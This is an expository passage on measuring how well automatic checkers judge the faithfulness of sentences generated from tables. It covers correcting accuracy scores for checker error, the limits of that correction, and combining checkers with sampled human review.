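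The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how often the generator makes errors. Here, 42 of the 66 rejected statements are wrong. If only three of the 300 statements were wrong, the checker would catch about two of them and wrongly reject about 30 others. The two acceptance rates are more useful to report, since a drop in the generator's error rate doesn't by itself change them.

### Altered sentences and the Adv-Acc score

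Chen and colleagues paired LogicNLG's true sentences with minimally altered false ones, for example by changing "more" to "less". The changes had to cover different kinds of inference.

The Adv-Acc score uses these pairs to test a generator. If sᵢ is a true sentence about table Tᵢ, s′ᵢ is its altered version and there are N pairs, then

Adv-Acc = (number of pairs with P(sᵢ | Tᵢ) > P(s′ᵢ | Tᵢ)) / N

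For example, a generator passes one pair if it assigns a higher probability to "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" than to the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". The LogicNLG generators scored between 56.2% and 66.0%. This test uses no checker, so a checker's mistakes can't distort the score. However, it covers only sentences that people wrote, and the generator might never produce anything like them.

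Developers can also raise Adv-Acc without making a generator better overall. Chen and colleagues randomly swapped names and numbers in the training sentences and trained a medium-sized GPT-2 to give the altered sentences a low probability. Its Adv-Acc rose from 64.3% to 65.4%, but its NLI-Acc fell from 74.6% to 73.0% and it wrote more nonsense.

The same pairs can test a checker, which should accept each true sentence and reject the altered one. The parser was right on 60% of the sentences and the entailment model on 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues did not publish separate rates for the true and the altered sentences, and an accuracy of 65% can mean very different things. Here are two hypothetical checkers:

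| | Faithful sentences accepted | Unfaithful sentences accepted | Accuracy on balanced pairs | Score if 21% of sentences are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 100% | 70% | 65% | 76% |
| Checker B | 65% | 35% | 65% | 41% |

Checker A is right on all the true sentences and 30% of the false ones, which averages 65% when there are equal numbers of each. When only 21% of a generator's sentences are true, its score is

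0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 0.70 ≈ 0.76

This is very close to what happened with LogicNLG, where the best generator had an NLI-Acc of 76.4% but people found slightly over 20% of its sentences fully correct.

### Deriving the correction

Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of sentences that are faithful, and p the share that the checker accepts. If t is the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate, the accepted sentences consist of faithful ones and unfaithful ones in these proportions:

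p = θt + (1 − θ)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(t − f), and therefore

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

In words:

true rate = (accepted share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

For checker A, this gives (0.763 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.21, the rate in the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

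An uncorrected score can be too high or too low. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show, it is right only when the true rate equals

f / (f + 1 − t)

For the hospital's checker, this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The checker overstates the faithfulness of generators below that level and understates it for those above. It also shrinks the differences between generators, so a real difference of 10 percentage points appears as only 6.

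The marked sentences don't need to contain the same proportion of errors as the test, as long as the checker's two rates are the same in both. A tester can therefore add unfaithful sentences to measure the false acceptance rate more precisely. These sentences should contain the generator's own errors, since deliberately altered sentences may be easier or harder for a checker to judge.

### How precise the corrected score is

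Errors in measuring the checker carry over into the corrected score. If the test has n sentences, and people have marked m₀ unfaithful and m₁ faithful ones to measure the checker, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

The margin of error for 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of this. Suppose the hospital's checker accepts 60% of a very large number of statements from a second generator. The corrected score is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. If 60 of the 300 marked statements are unfaithful, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. With 150 faithful and 150 unfaithful statements, it would be about 7.

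Lee and colleagues tested this approach at 21 true rates, running 10,000 simulations at each. Each simulation used 1,000 test items and 200 marked ones. The interval around the corrected score contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

The hospital could also ignore the checker and have people mark 300 statements from the second generator. The margin would then be about 6 points, better than either corrected result. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when half of the sentences are faithful, a checker that is equally good on faithful and unfaithful sentences must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct marking with the same number of marks. When 99% are faithful, the checker must be right more than 99% of the time.

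Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough. A hospital with a fairly accurate generator should therefore estimate the generator's error rate by marking a random sample of its output, and use the checker mainly to find individual errors. The correction saves work when the hospital can reuse old marks, but only if the checker's own error rates have not changed.

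### When the correction fails

The formula divides by t − f, so it is undefined when a checker accepts faithful and unfaithful sentences at the same rate, and it magnifies errors when the rates are close. If the rates are 60% and 40%, an error of 2 points in the accepted share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the true acceptance rate must exceed the false one.

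A bigger danger is that the rates differ from one generator to the next. Suppose Table-BERT had checker A's rates on all the LogicNLG generators. The weakest network had an NLI-Acc of 56.8%, so its corrected score would be

(0.568 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = −0.44

A share can't be negative, so these rates must be wrong for that network. One likely reason is that networks without earlier language training wrote more nonsense, which is easier to reject than a fluent false sentence.

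Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Table-BERT accepted 85.5% of the sentences from T5-base with PLoG training and 85.9% of those from T5-large without it. Correcting these scores with checker A's rates would leave them only about 1 point apart, but people judged 40.0% and 55.0% of the sampled sentences fully correct, respectively.

Correcting two systems' scores with the same rates can put the less accurate one ahead. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models grade two language models' exam answers as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The uncorrected scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its acceptance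 rates for the two differed by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

Measuring the judge's rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the estimated difference of −0.2 points had an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. Shared rates also failed in mathematics, where the judge's rates for the two models were not clearly different. The models were almost tied, but the corrected scores put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

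Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human marks. If h is the share of a marked sample that people found correct, the estimate is

θ = h + λ(accepted share in the whole test − accepted share in the marked sample)

When the checker is poor, λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on people. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. The method needs a separate marked sample from each system. Each sample should be random, because adding extra errors to it would bias h.

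A few mistakes in the marked sample can change the corrected score a lot. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, stating that they assumed the rates stayed constant. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. With two false matches in the marked sample instead of three, it would be 3.4%.

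The rates and the score must also count the same thing. Rates measured on single claims, for example, can't correct the share of whole summaries that pass. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions. The judge detected about a fifth of the failure patterns, but its score counted failures per conversational turn, so the researchers present their corrected figures only as rough illustrations. In one batch, the judge reported no failures, and the researchers conclude that only independent human marks could then put a limit on the true failure rate.

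### Checkers on new tables

The FreshTab program searches for events after a chosen date and Wikipedia pages created since then. It takes one table from each page and can balance the subjects. Onderková and colleagues used it to collect 100 tables with the same mix of subjects, mostly sport, as an older LogicNLG sample, and another 200 divided equally among sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

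Crowd workers marked errors in sentences that four models had written about 50 tables from each set. That came to 1,000 sentences per set. This table compares their marks with the same models' average TAPEX scores on the full sets, when the instructions told the models which kind of inference to use:

| Tables | TAPEX-Acc (%) | Passages people marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Older LogicNLG tables | 83 | 300 |
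| New tables, same mix of subjects | 82 | 226 |
| New tables, balanced subjects | 77 | 269 |

TAPEX scores were lowest on the balanced new tables, but people marked fewer passages incorrect there than on the old ones. A tester who relied on TAPEX could wrongly conclude that the models did well on the old tables because they had memorized them.

The correlation with human marks was 0.12 for TAPAS, 0.11 for TAPEX and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The judge had an advantage because its instructions closely followed the ones the crowd workers received. The workers' mistakes lower all three figures, but they can't explain why TAPAS and TAPEX did so much worse than the judge on the same marks.

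These correlations also suggest how well the correction would work. Suppose 65% of the sentences were faithful and each checker accepted 80% of them. Suppose also that the correlations compare verdicts on single sentences. The gap between the true and false acceptance rates would then be about 0.1 for TAPAS and TAPEX and 0.44 for the judge. With a gap of 0.1, the correction would multiply any error in the accepted share by ten.

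Empty outputs can also distort a comparison. TAPAS counts an empty output as correct, while TAPEX counts it as wrong. In one test on the balanced tables, the reasoning model Magistral returned nothing 11% of the time, which alone could put its TAPAS and TAPEX scores 11 points apart. A tester should count empty outputs separately before running any checker.

### Rankings that change with the checker

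Trigg (2026), in *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, a doctoral dissertation, compared 15 models on 700 cases from Logic2Text, 100 for each of its seven kinds of inference. Each model received a table and a logical form and put the logical form into words. Four checkers then scored the sentences. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | SP-Acc |
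|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79 | 72 | 74 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76 | 73 | 75 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75 | 75 | 82 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74 | 76 | 79 | 58 |

Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, came first on NLI-Acc. GPT-4.1 tied for first on TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, and GPT-5.1 came first on SP-Acc. With 700 sentences per model, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The reversal between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 is less likely to be chance, since GPT-4.1 was 7 points ahead on TAPEX-Acc and 6 points behind on SP-Acc.

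The checkers' scores differed most on sentences that state totals or averages. For the five largest or most advanced models, the average score on these sentences was 27% from the parser, 60% from Table-BERT, 78% from TAPAS and 83% from TAPEX. Trigg suggests that the parser has trouble with the many ways of wording a total or an average. A company that used one of these scores to choose a model for financial summaries could end up with the model whose wording best suits the checker.

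To see which verdicts were right, Trigg had a graduate student examine 280 sentences by Gemma 3 27B, 40 for each kind of inference. For each kind, Trigg aimed to pick 15 sentences that both TAPAS and TAPEX accepted, 15 that both rejected and 10 on which their verdicts differed. The student judged whether each sentence fully and correctly expressed its logical form. Logic2Text's logical forms are all true of their tables, so a sentence that passes this test is true as well.

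The student accepted 228 of the 280 sentences, or 81%. The sample contained far more rejected and disputed sentences than the model's ordinary output would, so this figure is not the model's overall accuracy.

Trigg then estimated how often both checkers had rejected a good sentence:

false rejection rate = (accepted by the student − accepted by both checkers − disputed) / rejected by both checkers

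The formula assumes that every sentence accepted by at least one checker was good. For ranks, such as "second highest", both checkers accepted 15 sentences, only one checker accepted another 10, and both rejected 15. The student accepted 32 sentences, 7 more than the 25 accepted by at least one checker, so at least 7 of the sentences that both rejected must have been good. That figure is a minimum because it would be higher if any of the 25 were bad.

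| Kind of inference | Accepted by the student | Accepted by both checkers | Disputed | Rejected by both checkers | Formula's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities | 40 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 100% |
| Totals and averages | 36 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 73% |
| Ranks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 47% |
| Comparisons | 36 | 16 | 17 | 7 | 43% |
| Superlatives | 29 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 31% |
| Unique values | 35 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 17% |
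| Counts | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 | −33% |

The assumption is false for counts, because the result is negative. The student accepted only 20 sentences about counts, so at least five of the 25 that one or both checkers had accepted were bad. If the minimum for counts is set to zero, the student accepted at least 40 of the 87 sentences that both checkers had rejected, or 46%.

This is strong evidence that two rejections don't prove a sentence false, but the exact figure is uncertain. The sentences all came from one model, and only one person marked them, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. Trigg also concludes that acceptance by both checkers is a reliable sign of a good sentence. But the published totals don't show how the student marked the sentences that both accepted, and the result for counts gives some reason to doubt this conclusion.

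A smaller check covered two sets of sentences that Trigg chose because Table-BERT and TAPEX disagreed on them unusually often. Of 61 sentences that only one model had rejected, 26 were wrong, so in these sets a single rejection was more often a false alarm than a real error.

### Combining checkers and sending disagreements to people

Trigg proposes treating disagreement between checkers as a sign of uncertainty. This works best if the checkers make different mistakes. TAPAS and TAPEX are a poor pair because both were trained on TabFact's edited sentences. Code and a judge model are a better pair, since code can calculate exactly and a judge can recognise an invented cause. The judge should come from a different developer than the model that writes the code.

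Once the prompts and thresholds are fixed, the tester runs both checkers on every statement in the test and groups the statements by the two verdicts. If the code fails to run or the judge can't decide, the statement goes with the disagreements.

People then mark a random sample from each group without seeing the verdicts, which could influence them. Here is a hypothetical result for 20,000 statements, one day's output in the earlier hospital example:

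| Verdicts | Statements | Marked by people | Faithful in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 17,600 | 600 | 99.5% | 88 |
| Disagree | 1,800 | 200 | 80% | 360 |
| Both reject | 600 | 100 | 30% | 420 |

The tester multiplies each group's error rate by its size and adds the results, which gives 868 errors, or 4.3% of all statements. This calculation doesn't need the correction formula or its assumption about constant rates, because people have marked a sample of every group from the system being tested. Pooling the 900 marked statements would give an error rate of 12.6%, which is too high because doubtful statements make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

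In daily use, reviewers would check every statement that at least one checker rejected. If they corrected all the errors in those statements, about 88 errors would remain in the statements that both checkers accepted. That estimate is based on only three errors in a sample of 600, so the true number could be from about 20 to 260. The group that both checkers accepted therefore needs the largest sample, and the hospital should keep marking some of it after the test ends. If the hospital changes the generator, the prompt or either checker, it has to measure all three groups again.

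Checking 2,400 statements a day at 30 seconds each would take 20 hours. The hospital could save 5 of those hours by automatically deleting the 600 statements that both checkers rejected, but about 180 of them would be true. If one of those reported an abnormal result, deleting it would omit that result from the text.
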